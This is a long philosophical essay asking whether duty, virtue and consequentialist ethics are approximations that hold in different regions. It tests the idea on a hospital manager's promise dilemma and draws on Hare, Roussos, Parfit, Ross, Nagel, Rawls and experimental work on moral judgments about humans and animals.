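A deontologist will say that duties aren't approximations to anything. People need approximations because they don't know enough, so they need them less as they become better informed. Hare's archangel, who knows enough to need none, would take a healthy patient's organs if doing so really would have the best results, with every side effect included. The deontologist thinks that even the archangel may not take them, because the patient's right to life doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. She will also say that the doctor's comforting lie wrongs the patient as much at their last consultation as at their first.

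Most people share her judgment about the organs, but Hare can explain why. He discusses a sheriff who hangs an innocent man and somehow knows that nobody will ever find out. People who have learned, for good reasons, to be horrified by such killings will be horrified by this one too, even though those reasons don't apply to it. This explanation defends consequentialism against the objection, but it gives nobody a reason to become a consequentialist, because the horror can't help us decide which side is right if both can explain it.

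The deontologist can also turn the approximation argument around. She might say that people have a duty to help others, and that calculating consequences approximates this duty well when nobody has a special claim, as when allocating most of a vaccination budget. She would add that the calculation goes wrong once rights or promises are involved. Hare himself points out that a Kantian could use two levels. The Kantian would choose simple maxims whose acceptance leads people to act as much as possible like an archangel who applied the categorical imperative directly to each case. People's limits make simple principles necessary whichever ethical theory is correct, so those limits can't show that the correct theory is consequentialism.

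The formal version of the view has the same gap. Kanwal and colleagues say that they don't argue for any ethical theory. They treat rules as restrictions on the plans a person searches, and virtue as a learned habit that lets her act without looking ahead at all. They then judge each strategy by its "regret":

regret = *M*(best possible plan) − *M*(chosen plan)

Here *M* is total welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. By this measure, breaking a promise adds no regret if it lowers nobody's welfare, so a deontologist who insists on keeping such a promise has either made a mistake or used a shortcut that didn't help in this case. The model is useful for comparing strategies once people agree that welfare is what matters, but it can't help persuade someone who denies that.

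### Is this only practical advice?

A second objection comes from the consequentialist side. In *Deontic Fictionalism*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) says that effective altruists can value the protection that duties give in practice without doubting consequentialism as a theory. A consequentialist can accept the norm "don't violate rights, even if you think it's for the best" because people who follow it do less harm. He suggests that many people are drawn to deontology because they think accepting this sensible norm commits them to a deontological explanation of it.

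On this view, "effective theory" is the wrong name for what Kulveit describes. A fielder who wants to catch a ball should watch it and forget about Newton's equations, but "watch the ball" isn't a rival theory of motion. Similarly, "keep your promises" may be excellent advice without being an account of what makes acts right. The objection seems correct, but Kulveit could give up the word "theory" without changing what he recommends, since he says that following duties is often the best decision procedure. The objection matters more to someone who hoped to show that deontology and virtue ethics are each true in their own region, because Kulveit's argument, like Wimsatt's, supports only the use of several decision procedures.

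Practical advice may itself be part of morality. In *Moral Decision Guides*, Holly Smith (2022) gives the example of Mayor Katya, who ought to cut her city's budget in the least damaging way but doesn't know whether cutting education or public transport would do less damage. Many philosophers would supplement her theory of what is objectively right with guides for people who lack information. Peter Graham holds that such guides are counsels of rationality, while Smith argues that they are moral principles. If Smith is right, a mayor who ignores a good guide fails morally, even if the cuts turn out well. But the guides' purpose is still to help people apply the objective theory, so they aren't a second criterion of rightness.

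### When a careful calculation still conflicts with a duty

Kulveit answers that the calculation is probably wrong. Amid rapid progress in machine learning and gloomy predictions about its safety, some people suggested extreme measures, such as sabotaging other people's work. He thinks such proposals look like bad bets once one considers how others would respond and the effects on trust and cooperation. People who had followed the duty from the start would have come closer to what a consequentialist should want.

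Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, agrees that acting on a crude sum of the most obvious consequences is "clearly daft", and says that no sound utilitarian recommends it. Kulveit is warier, and dislikes the word "naive" because it suggests that intelligent people who have thought for a few hours are safe from this mistake. He says he was most prone to such mistakes when consequentialism seemed to him the only sensible theory.

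G. E. Moore gave the strictest version of this answer much earlier, in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He accepted that breaking a generally useful rule is sometimes for the best, but thought that people know too little about the effects of their acts, and want the results too much, to recognise these exceptions. He concluded that they should never break a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised.

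Some invented numbers show when "never break a promise" is good advice. Suppose that in 2,000 cases where someone is tempted to break a promise, breaking it would be best in 100. By calculating carefully, people identify 90 of these exceptions, but they also wrongly find an exception in 15 per cent of the other 1,900 cases, which is 285. When they conclude that they should break a promise, they are therefore right in only 90 of 375 cases, or 24 per cent. If better calculators identified the same 90 exceptions but wrongly found one in only 1 per cent of the other cases, that figure would rise to 83 per cent, and "never" would be bad advice for them.

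Moore's argument also ignores the stakes. Even at 24 per cent, breaking the promise has the better expected result if the gain from a real exception is more than about three times the loss from a false one. At *n* = 1,000 the manager should still break her promise, because the loss of trust seems very unlikely to cause a third as many deaths as she would prevent. At *n* = 5 the answer depends on the size of that loss, which she has no good way to estimate. Kulveit would presumably advise her to keep her word.

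His answer gives her a reason to distrust her calculation, but no rule for when to stop distrusting it. The calculation may still favour breaking the promise after she has rechecked it, asked colleagues to look for mistakes, and included the effects on trust and on her own character. In that case, on Kulveit's view, the duty has no authority of its own to weigh against the result, whereas a deontologist would say it still binds her. The duty is also only as reliable as the experience it is based on. Stenseke warns of "optimistic conservatism", the assumption that familiar rules must exist for good reasons, and points out that a convention can be stable even when a different one would be better for everybody.

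Kulveit admits that he has no simple theory of when to use which approximation. He notes that physicists also rely on a lot of unstated judgment about what they can ignore, and thinks this is probably the best people can do in ethics for now. But the manager can't test her approximations as physicists and engineers can, because if she keeps her promise, she will see which patients die but never find out how many people her honesty saved.

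## Theories as partial models, or as answers to different values

Hare and Kulveit both think that consequentialism is the full theory and that duties and virtues approximate it. Someone who doubts this doesn't have to choose another theory as the full one. She might think that every familiar theory is a simplified model, useful for some purposes but false if taken literally, or that there are several basic kinds of moral value and each theory describes one of them well. Both views explain why a theory can be convincing in one case and hard to believe in the next, but they imply different things about what the hospital manager with the promised drug should do.

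### Ethical theories as models

Roussos (2022), in *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, argues that much work in ethics can be interpreted as modelling, "the form of inquiry familiar from science". He explains the method in more detail in a companion paper on rational belief, *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* (2021), which starts with the fish in a pond. To predict their numbers, he uses the equation

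N(next week) = 4 × N(this week) × [1 − N(this week)]

where N is the number of fish as a share of what the pond can hold. The equation ignores fishing and the differences between individual fish, and he doesn't claim that it holds for other ponds. He then studies the equation in place of the pond.

Some of its results are believable. If the pond is 20 per cent full, it will be 64 per cent full a week later and 92 per cent full the week after that. But if it is exactly half full, the equation implies that it will be completely full next week and then empty for ever. At 49 per cent, the fish almost die out but recover. The extinction at exactly 50 per cent is a side effect of simplification, not a reason to warn the owner of a real pond. Roussos calls such side effects artefacts, and thinks a model needs a "key", like the key to a map, so that users know which results to take seriously.

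He also borrows an example in which scientists model water as a continuous fluid to study waves, and as a collection of separate particles to explain how a drop of ink spreads. The models contradict each other, but scientists keep both because each is good enough for its purpose and neither is meant to describe water completely.

Models in ethics don't need equations. *Ethics as Generative Modelling* (Copeland, 2024) reports that Roussos's examples include thought experiments and paradigm cases, from which people can derive principles. In ScioWire's *Modelling in normative ethics*, a short extract from his 2022 paper, Roussos also discusses someone who studies duties of reciprocity separately from all other moral considerations. He says this person is working under distorted conditions. In real life, a duty to return a favour usually comes mixed with other considerations, much as a real slope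 always has some friction.

Roussos thinks that modelling offers a middle ground between philosophers who want a general theory of ethics and those who think ethics shouldn't have one, as well as a new perspective on pluralism. As Copeland describes it, people can look at a moral problem through several models, each focused on a different aspect, without reducing the problem to any one of them. Disagreement between the models is then no reason to discard all but one.

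Counterexamples also lose some of their force. In the companion paper, Roussos says that a counterexample counts directly against a model only if it falls within the model's scope. If the same holds in ethics, the case of the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five doesn't refute a consequentialist model built for vaccination budgets. A modeller could easily abuse this rule by declaring every embarrassing case out of scope. Roussos wants modellers to state the scope in advance and to check whether their conclusions depend on their simplifications.

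One of his examples of such a check comes from the study of voting. A majority can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. Simulations suggested that these cycles become more likely as the electorate grows, which made democracy look irrational. But this result depended on the assumption that voters were equally likely to hold every possible ranking of the options. Christian List proved that with suitable departures from this assumption, even slight ones, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows.

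The manager can run a similar check. The consequentialist calculation assumed that all *n* later patients would die without the drug. Suppose instead that each has a 30 per cent chance of surviving without it, while the first patient has none. The expected net gain from breaking the promise is then 0.7*n* − 1 lives, not *n* − 1. At *n* = 1,000 it falls from 999 lives to 699, which hardly matters. At *n* = 5 it falls from 4 to 2.5, so a smaller loss of trust would be enough to outweigh it. She should therefore trust the model's result more at *n* = 1,000 than at *n* = 5.

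In *A plea for modelling in ethics*, Bykvist and Roussos (2025) recommend that ethicists use models more widely, alongside other methods. Models are more local and less ambitious than theories, so people can use them without first agreeing on the foundations of ethics. Bykvist and Roussos also think a shared model can break deadlocks, because it helps both sides make their principles precise and find where they disagree.

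For example, a consequentialist and a deontologist could agree on a model in which the manager breaks her promise if

*n* − 1 − *c* > *w*

Here *c* is the harm from lost trust, as before, and *w* is the weight of the promise itself, both measured in lives. The consequentialist sets *w* at 0, and a deontologist who accepts a threshold might set it at 10. If they agree that *c* is 2, the left side is 2 at *n* = 5, so the consequentialist breaks the promise and the deontologist keeps it. If they learn that *c* is 5 instead, they both keep it. They can therefore use the model to see whether they disagree about how patients will react or about how much promises matter. If they disagree about promises, they can't use it to find the right value of *w*. A strict deontologist may refuse to measure a promise in lives, and the model can represent her view only if *w* is infinite.

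### A dispute in medical ethics

Doctors and nurses often have to make decisions that philosophers can leave open. *The normative background of empirical-ethical research* notes that having many ethical theories rarely causes practical problems within philosophy, but applied ethics has to deal with concrete cases. Many people who work on these cases distrust general theories, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, most philosophically inclined contributors to bioethics avoid "high moral theory".

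Doug Hardman and Phil Hutchinson share this distrust. They argue that ethics is rooted in particular, everyday concerns, so clinicians should spend less time learning theories and more on material such as real patients' accounts. *Ethical theories as multiple models* (Wagner, 2023) uses Roussos's idea to defend the theories. Wagner argues that if they are partial, simplified descriptions of moral life, clinicians can use several together. A doctor might notice that a long operation will delay other patients by thinking as a consequentialist, and that the patient having it never agreed to part of it by thinking as a deontologist.

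One of the two main objections in Hardman and Hutchinson's reply, *Whose models?* (2023), is that it seems absurd for clinicians to study a simplified version of a situation when they have the real one in front of them. Hardman and Hutchinson compare someone who studies models of moral situations to an archaeologist who spends years digging up an ancient city but refuses to visit it in a time machine.

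This objection isn't very strong. Engineers can touch a column, but they still use a model to calculate what load it will bear. Similarly, the manager could spend an hour with each of her six patients and learn a great deal about them, including facts that no theory would have led her to look for. But she still wouldn't know whether a promise to one of them matters more than the lives of the other five.

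Their other objection is that modelling begs the question. Ecologists who model a pond agree about what affects the number of fish, so they can agree about what to leave out. In ethics, people disagree about what matters. If the manager models her choice by counting survivors, she has already assumed that the promise has no weight of its own. She can admit this in the model's key, and a colleague can build another model that includes the promise. This is better than hiding the assumption, but the two models give opposite verdicts, so the original disagreement becomes one about which model to use.

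Hardman and Hutchinson quote Wagner, who called the theories' contributions "clearly complementary". That seems right about what the theories help people notice, but their verdicts conflict at *n* = 5. Copeland is less worried about such conflicts and argues that, for very complex problems, building models together can matter more than the results. A hospital with six months to write a policy on scarce drugs could follow this advice, but the manager has to act before her patients die.

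### What makes a model reliable

On the modelling view, a theory is reliable in a region if it is good enough there for its purpose. If the manager only wants help noticing what matters, deontology may be reliable at *n* = 5 even if its verdict is wrong, because it reminds her that the first patient relied on her word. It would be odd to call this an approximation, since the theory has picked out one feature of the case rather than come close to some figure or answer.

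The word "approximation" fits ethical theories much better if the person using them wants the correct verdict. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers describes a moral model as something that takes ordinary facts about a case and predicts the moral facts, such as whether turning the trolley is right. A good model can oversimplify, and two valuable models of the same subject can be inconsistent with each other. Each can still be an approximation, because there are moral facts for its predictions to match. But Powers also points out that it is often hard to tell when a moral model has failed.

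People who can't easily check their predictions are tempted to make a model match every judgment they already hold. Powers calls this overfitting and gives Kant as an example. Kant thought we should treat everyone as an end and never merely as a means, yet he also defended the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reached this view, but it is as if someone had taken a good general principle and added an exception to fit the opinions of the time. The piecewise approach makes overfitting easy. Someone who dislikes what a theory implies about a case can always draw a new region around it, and with enough regions her views will match all her past judgments but give her little guidance on the next case.

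What "approximation" means also depends on what one thinks moral facts are. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* suggests that ethics is a very general way of deciding what to do, rather than a way of describing something that exists independently of us. Someone who accepts this can still use models to work out what her principles imply, but those models can't approximate an independent moral truth. At most, they might approximate what she would decide if she had much longer to think.

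### Parfit's mountain

The theories might contradict one another only because philosophers haven't finished improving them. According to *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, the usual view is that the main ethical traditions disagree both about which acts are right and about why. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three of these traditions, Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism, agree about which acts are wrong. He compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

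Parfit combined the three in his Triple Theory. It holds that an act is wrong just when some principle disallows such acts and that principle meets three conditions:

1. It is one of the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
2. It is one of the only principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
3. Nobody could reasonably reject it.

Parfit reached the surprising conclusion that Kantian and consequentialist principles are the same, and one of his cases shows why. One person is stranded on a rock and five on another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one rock. Parfit thought the lone person could rationally choose a principle that saves the five, since their lives give her a good enough reason, though she could also rationally choose one that saves her. The five could not rationally choose a principle that lets them die to save her. So the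 only principle all six could rationally choose is the one that saves the five. He argued more generally that everyone has impartial reasons to choose the principles that make things go best, and that nobody's personal reasons decisively outweigh these. The argument depends on this last premise, which anyone who thinks people always have decisive reason to save their own lives will reject.

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves out many people's views. Parfit's consequentialists judge acts by the principles that it would be best for everyone to accept. A consequentialist who breaks a promise whenever *n* − 1 is greater than *c* judges each act separately and will sometimes reach a different verdict. So will a deontologist who thinks that promises bind regardless of what everyone could rationally choose. Virtue ethics isn't one of the three theories the argument covers.

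Under the Triple Theory, the manager has to find out what would happen if everyone accepted a principle that lets hospitals break such promises to save five people. Patients would learn of it, and no one could rely on a promise of a scarce drug again. If the harm from this across all hospitals outweighed the lives saved, she should keep her word at *n* = 5, even if breaking it would do more good on this occasion. Otherwise she should probably break it. Either way, she wouldn't need a selection rule, because the improved theories would agree in every region. Today's versions might still approximate the Triple Theory and be reliable wherever they already match it.

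In "Hiking the Range", a commentary on Parfit in the same work, Susan Wolf doubted that there is only one mountain. She thought the different traditions might have found different things of value, and that no single principle has to unite them.

### Ross's duties and Nagel's fragments

W. D. Ross defended a view of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, to make amends for wrongs, to return favours, to distribute happiness according to merit, to help others, to improve ourselves and not to harm people. He called them "prima facie" duties. Each always counts in favour of an act, but others can outweigh it. Ross compared them to physical forces. Gravity always pulls on a body, but how the body moves depends on all the forces acting on it.

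Ross used an example against utilitarians. Suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, and everything else is equal. A utilitarian has to say we should break the promise. Ross thought only a much greater difference could justify breaking it. He gave no formula for how much greater it must be, and quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception".

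If Ross is right, "keep your promises" correctly states one duty rather than approximating a deeper principle. It becomes an approximation only when someone uses it alone to work out what she ought to do overall, as a physicist might calculate an object's fall from gravity and ignore the air. This works well for a stone but badly for a feather. Deontology would then be reliable in cases where promises or rights far outweigh everything else, such as when someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and nobody needs rescuing.

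Thomas Nagel went further in his essay "The Fragmentation of Value" (1977). He distinguished five kinds of value that can conflict:

- special obligations, such as those that come from a promise or a job
- general rights, which limit what anyone may do to anyone else
- utility, the effects of an act on everybody's well-being
- perfectionist ends, such as scientific discovery or great art, valued apart from their benefits to people
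- commitment to one's own projects

Nagel thought these values conflict because people can look at the world from several points of view. Someone can think of herself as a mother or a doctor with ties to particular people, and can also think about the world impersonally. He saw no reason to expect values with such different sources to share a scale. He also rejected a fixed ranking, since no single kind of value seems to win every time. He thought people can still make correct decisions by using good judgment, even if they can't state a general rule that explains them. But in some dilemmas there are decisive reasons for each of two incompatible acts, and then any choice will be arbitrary. This is much worse than choosing between two equally good restaurants, because here people need a reason to choose one act over the other and don't have one.

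On Nagel's view, utilitarianism could be a good account of utility that goes wrong when people extend it to rights and promises. Calling it an approximation would be a mistake, just as a map of a country's rivers isn't an approximate map of its roads. The engineering comparison required both formulas to estimate the same quantity, which these theories don't do. "Reliable in a region" could still mean that in some cases only one kind of value matters much, so a theory of that value is enough. But a real dilemma has no correct verdict for a theory to match, so no theory can be reliable in that sense.

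This supports the piecewise approach less than it may seem to, because Ross and Nagel separate the considerations that bear on a decision, whereas the piecewise approach assigns different decisions to different theories. A single case, such as the manager's, can involve several kinds of value.

### The manager's promise again

At *n* = 1,000, nearly everyone agrees that the manager should break her promise, but they disagree about what she owes afterwards. If deontology is only a model, and this case is outside its scope, she can set it aside. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel some compunction and must try to make it up to the other person. On his view, the manager would owe her first patient an explanation and the best care still available. A consequentialist might recommend the same things because they comfort the patient and preserve trust, but those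 reasons would not apply if the patient had fallen into a coma and nobody else knew about the promise. Ross would say that the manager still had a duty she failed to discharge, even if she could do little about it. A modeller could include such duties in a better model, but only if she already had some reason to believe in them.

At *n* = 5, the modeller should improve her estimates of the loss of trust and of each patient's chances, and check whether the verdict changes. Ross would want the same facts, but wouldn't expect to get a formula from them. The difference between five lives and one is far greater than the difference between 1,001 units and 1,000, which suggests that he might accept breaking the promise, though two sensible people could follow his method and disagree. If Nagel is right, this dilemma may have no correct answer, in which case, once the manager knows the facts, more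 modelling would waste her patients' time. But she would find it hard to tell such a dilemma from a question whose answer she hasn't found, because thoughtful people disagree about both.

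## What could make a theory reliable in one region and not another

Anyone who wants to follow different theories in different cases needs a feature to sort the cases by and a reason to think that feature affects which theory gets the right answer. Engineers have both for columns. They sort columns by slenderness, and the theory of how steel yields explains why slenderness matters. In ethics, people have proposed sorting cases by scale, public role, familiarity, the kind of being involved, whether they concern a practice or an act, and how much the person deciding can find out.

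### Scale

*We should choose between moral theories based on the scale*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assigns virtue ethics to friends, family and looking after oneself, deontology to civil and human rights, and utilitarianism to the future of humanity. It supports this with an analogy from physics. The electric force between two electrons is about 4 × 10⁴² times as strong as the gravity between them, so physicists ignore the gravity. Between planets they ignore the electric force, because a planet's positive and negative charges almost exactly cancel. The post argues that obligations to particular people cancel in a similar way as the group gets larger. On this view, a parent has duties to her own child, a state has duties to children in general, and at the scale of humanity the only duty left is to preserve life.

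But duties don't cancel the way charges do, because they don't have opposite signs. If two parents each have a duty to favour their own child, an official who serves both families can reasonably treat the children alike, but each parent still has her duty. This suggests that the relevant factor is who is deciding, not how many people the decision affects.

A reader asked the author how to choose between investing $100 in one's family and donating it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The author replied that it depends, and that a single parent who needs the money for her children's medicine should buy the medicine first, even if the illness isn't life-threatening. This answer is sensible, but it isn't based on scale. Buying the medicine affects one family, while donating contributes to a global programme. The scale depends on which option she takes, so she can't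 use it to choose between them.

Utilitarianism can also go wrong at the largest scale. Suppose that killing one innocent scientist would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, and that ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected gain is 10,000 lives, so a utilitarian who ignores side effects would approve of the killing. But most people would say that the scientist still has a right not to be killed.

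*Utilitarianism and others* proposes a similar division, with everyday morality for getting on with neighbours and utilitarianism for public policy, but it also puts an upper limit on utilitarianism's range. It says utilitarianism "swiftly devolves into fun with maths" when the future is infinite. If infinitely many happy people will live, the total happiness is infinite whether or not a policy saves a million more of them, so comparing totals can't show that saving them is better. This division therefore puts the very long run outside utilitarianism's range, while the forum post treats the future of humanity as where utilitarianism works best.

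### Public role

The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), defended utilitarianism as a guide for public officials more than for private individuals. Officials usually know what a policy will do to most people, but not what it will do to any particular person. A minister who moves money into vaccination may expect 200 fewer deaths without being able to name anyone she will save. She also ought to be impartial, so the utilitarian detachment that would be a fault in a friend can help her do her job well. And because she mostly acts through general, public rules, she has to count the effects of people knowing them, which makes it harder to justify secretly sacrificing someone.

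John Harris's "The Survival Lottery" (1975) describes a policy with all these features that most people would still reject. Everyone gets a number. When doctors could save two or more dying patients with transplants but have no organs available, a computer draws the number of a healthy person, whom the doctors then kill. The scheme is public and impartial, and officials know only the statistics. A utilitarian can object that people would live in fear, or take less care of their health because they could count on a transplant. But most people who find the lottery horrifying would probably not change their minds if they learned that these effects were small.

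### Practices and acts

In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice, such as punishment or promising, from justifying an act within it. A legislator can ask whether a system of punishment does more good than the alternatives, but a judge should ask only whether this defendant broke the law. Rawls compared the judge's position to baseball. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time, people would think he was joking. Similarly, the point of promising is that the promiser gives up the freedom to reconsider on general utilitarian grounds.

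Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarianism against the charge that it would require officials to punish innocent people. He imagined an institution called "telishment", in which officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think society will benefit. A utilitarian legislator would have good reason to reject it, because citizens could never tell whether a convicted person was guilty or whether they would be next.

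This explains well why the manager might be bound by her promise at *n* = 5, but it is less helpful at *n* = 1,000. Rawls accepted that the practice of promising includes some excuses, so a disaster might release her, but the practice doesn't specify how many deaths count as a disaster.

Some practices also benefit many people by treating a few terribly. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls rejected utilitarianism as a standard for institutions, partly because it could allow a society to restrict some people's liberty for the greater benefit of others. He had come to think people need rights most in the design of institutions, where his earlier paper had used utilitarianism.

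### Familiarity

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional reactions shaped by evolution, culture and personal experience, and the manual mode is slow, deliberate reasoning. In "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014), he argues that people should rely less on their automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, because it would take a miracle for those reactions to suit conditions that had no part in shaping them. He also thinks that automatic reactions tend to support deontological judgments and deliberate reasoning tends to support consequentialist ones. Together, these claims imply relying on ordinary duties for familiar problems and on consequentialism for unfamiliar ones, such as climate change.

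There is some evidence that the reactions are as crude as Greene says. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, asked 400 Americans to rate killing one individual to save five from a runaway trolley, from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). When the victim was a human, the average rating was 4.19 for flipping a switch and 2.86 for pushing the victim off a footbridge. When the victim was a zebra, the ratings were 5.03 and 3.95. Pushing lowered the rating by roughly the same amount for both species, as we would expect if people have a quick aversion to hands-on harm that doesn't depend much on the victim.

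However, experience improves a person's reactions only if she gets feedback on her mistakes. Roman slave owners had lifelong experience of slavery, and their culture had centuries of it, but the people harmed by their mistakes had no power to correct the owners. Deliberation also does not have to lead to consequentialism. Kant deliberated at length without becoming a consequentialist, and a deontologist can reason through a new problem by asking who has a claim on whom.

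### Kind of being

Robert Nozick discussed the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), though he didn't fully endorse it. It resembles Christopher Stone's plan to use different principles for people, animals and the environment. Kant thought people's rational nature gives them a worth that has no equivalent, so nobody may trade one person for several. Animals' suffering counts, but on this view they lack the rational nature that rules out such trades. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, but that it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five.

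Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* gives a consequentialist reason for the same split. Consequentialists have good reasons to act like deontologists, but many of those reasons apply only in human society. If a hospital killed a patient for his organs, other patients would hear about it and stay away. Killing chickens doesn't have this effect because chickens on other farms don't hear about it.

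A Kantian may deny that her theory applies only to people. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* derives an account of animals' moral standing from Kant's philosophy and concludes that performing painful, invasive or fatal medical experiments on them is wrong. The slogan also has implausible results in ordinary life. A vet could save five dogs belonging to strangers by using the organs of one healthy dog, and needs only its owner's consent. Since only animals would be sacrificed or saved, the slogan implies that the owner should consent unless the side effects are bad enough. Many owners would think that consenting betrayed an animal that trusted them.

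Philosophers often assume that Nozick's slogan at least describes what most people think. Caviola and colleagues tested this in ten studies with 4,662 participants. In the first, 905 Americans each read about a single species, in which a virus would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected 10 healthy ones to find a vaccine. Participants rated infecting the 10 on a scale from 1 to 7, then gave the smallest number of lives saved that would justify killing 10, or answered that killing them was never right.

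| Species | Average rating | Said "never right" | Median number to be saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

If people were utilitarians about animals, their ratings should be near 7 and nobody should answer "never". But the ratings for animals are just above 4, the point labelled "neither right nor wrong". Expecting a 7 might be unfair, since people often avoid the end of a scale. Another of the studies, with 557 participants, offers a better benchmark because it also asked about destroying 10 paintings or chairs to save 100. The average was 5.83 for these objects, 4.70 for dogs and pigs, and 3.28 for humans, which puts animals slightly more than halfway from humans to objects.

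People might accept harming some animals to save more because they are less averse to harming animals than humans, or because they care more about the best total outcome when animals are involved. To separate these explanations, Caviola and colleagues gave 113 people dilemmas in which harming a few would save more, and others in which the harm would outweigh the harm prevented and would be done only for a selfish reason, such as winning money. Someone who objects to the harm in both kinds of dilemma is averse to harm, while someone who objects only in the second kind is concerned with the total outcome. Participants were much more averse to harming humans than pigs, but their concern for the total outcome did not differ significantly between the two.

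"Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?" concludes that the constraint against harming a few to save many gets weaker as people value the victim less, but doesn't disappear. It was weaker for animals than for humans even when the animals were described as able to suffer and think more than some of the humans. This looks more like one theory whose constraint varies in strength than two theories, one for animals and one for people. Nozick's slogan, which the title quotes, could still be right if people are wrong, but its defenders can't cite common sense to support it.

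### What a person can find out

An online essay from 2026 compares ethical theories to learning algorithms. Programmers choose a sorting algorithm because it suits their data, not because it is true. According to the essay, ethical theories compactly store a huge number of past moral judgments, and the important difference between them is how the people who hold them change their minds when they learn something new.

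A utilitarian keeps revising her estimates of what will happen, so she adapts quickly, but a slight revision can completely change what she does. At *n* = 5, for instance, a utilitarian manager breaks her promise if she thinks the loss of trust will cause 3.9 deaths and keeps it if she thinks it will cause 4.1. Other people find it hard to rely on a utilitarian, and she can easily nudge an estimate towards what she already wanted. The essay recommends utilitarian thinking where more effort reliably produces better estimates, as in deciding which charities to fund.

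A deontologist follows a set of rules and is hard to talk out of them with a clever argument. This makes rules a good basis for a country's laws, which have to survive generations of people looking for loopholes. But rules fail by changing too slowly, and they may do badly in circumstances nobody foresaw. For example, a manager with a strict rule about promises will keep her word at *n* = 5 even after she learns that no other patient will ever hear about it.

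A virtue ethicist asks what kind of person her choices are making her, which helps her notice the combined effect of acts that look trivial one at a time. Her views change gradually. The essay recommends virtue ethics for chaotic periods, when she can't tell whether an act will do good or harm. But she can get stuck with whatever her culture admires or become too attached to her image of herself, and it is hard to write virtues down or check whether someone has them. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), which the essay recommends, treats virtues as "amortized ethical policies", meaning roughly that a person works out how to act once and then reuses the answer. The paper also describes a more general trade-off. Someone who fixes her values may lock in a mistake, but if she lets all of them change, she may drift away from anything she would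 recognise as moral.

Thomson's surgeon is a counterexample here too. He knows exactly who will live and who will die, so his case should be ideal for consequentialism, yet it is the standard objection to the theory.

The essay disagrees with Greene about unfamiliar problems. Greene thinks people most need to calculate when problems are new, because he worries that old reactions won't fit new conditions. According to the essay, simple consequentialist calculation would be especially dangerous during the arrival of artificial general intelligence, partly because the situation would be so new that people's predictions might not fit it either. Both worries are reasonable, so unfamiliarity probably makes every theory less reliable, but it doesn't follow that any one of them becomes the best.

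### One case in several regions

The manager can now describe her case in six ways. Here is what each would imply at *n* = 5.

| Variable | The manager's case | Theory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One hospital, which is neither a family nor humanity | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public role | She is allocating a public resource | Consequentialism | Break the promise, unless lost trust would cost four lives or more |
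| Practice or act | She is acting within the practice of promising | Deontology | Keep it |
| Familiarity | Few people have faced anything like it | Consequentialism | Break it, with the same exception |
| Kind of being | Everyone involved is human | Deontology | Keep it |
| Information | She can predict the deaths but not the loss of trust | Unclear | Unclear |

The two criteria also conflict when a judge must decide whether to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. The judge is a public official, which supports using consequentialism, but is also acting within a practice, which supports following its rules. Goodin could reply that he was mainly thinking of general policies, and that a utilitarian would want judges to follow the law. In that case, public role isn't what separates the regions, since the judge and the minister both have one.

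The manager can't settle the matter by counting rows, because scale and public role overlap. Officials tend to make the decisions that affect the most people, so counting both rows could count one reason twice. She could rank the variables instead, but she would need an argument for the ranking.

She might instead use all six variables at once. Even if each has only two values, such as "familiar" and "unfamiliar", this gives 2⁶ = 64 regions, and she would have to find out which theory is most reliable in each. Testing 25 cases per region would take 1,600 cases, and she would need to know the correct verdict in every one. Even then, a theory that is right 80 per cent of the time would often score as low as 72 per cent or as high as 88 in a region, so she could easily confuse it with one that is right 70 per cent of the time.

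### Testing reliability without an answer key

Because nobody has a list of correct verdicts, philosophers usually rely on people's considered judgments, the ones they still hold after calm reflection. Rawls called the process of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit each other "reflective equilibrium". A theory would be reliable in a region if it matched most of the considered judgments there.

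But the test is circular if someone used the same judgments to draw the region, which is a form of the overfitting Powers describes. She could guard against this as statisticians do, by using half her cases to draw the regions and the other half to test them. That would expose a region drawn to fit a few odd judgments, but not a bias that affects both halves, such as one she might have from growing up with strict rules about promises.

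The judgments also depend on how the choice is presented. Killing 10 humans to save 100 got an average rating of 2.85 in the vaccine story. When Caviola and colleagues put the question to 142 other people in a few abstract sentences, the average was 4.12, though the short version may have left some of them unsure whether the 10 would have died anyway. They also describe an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets in which participants could redirect an electric shock from five mice to one. In a hypothetical case, 66 per cent of people said they would do it, but 84 per cent pressed the button when they believed the mice were about to be shocked.

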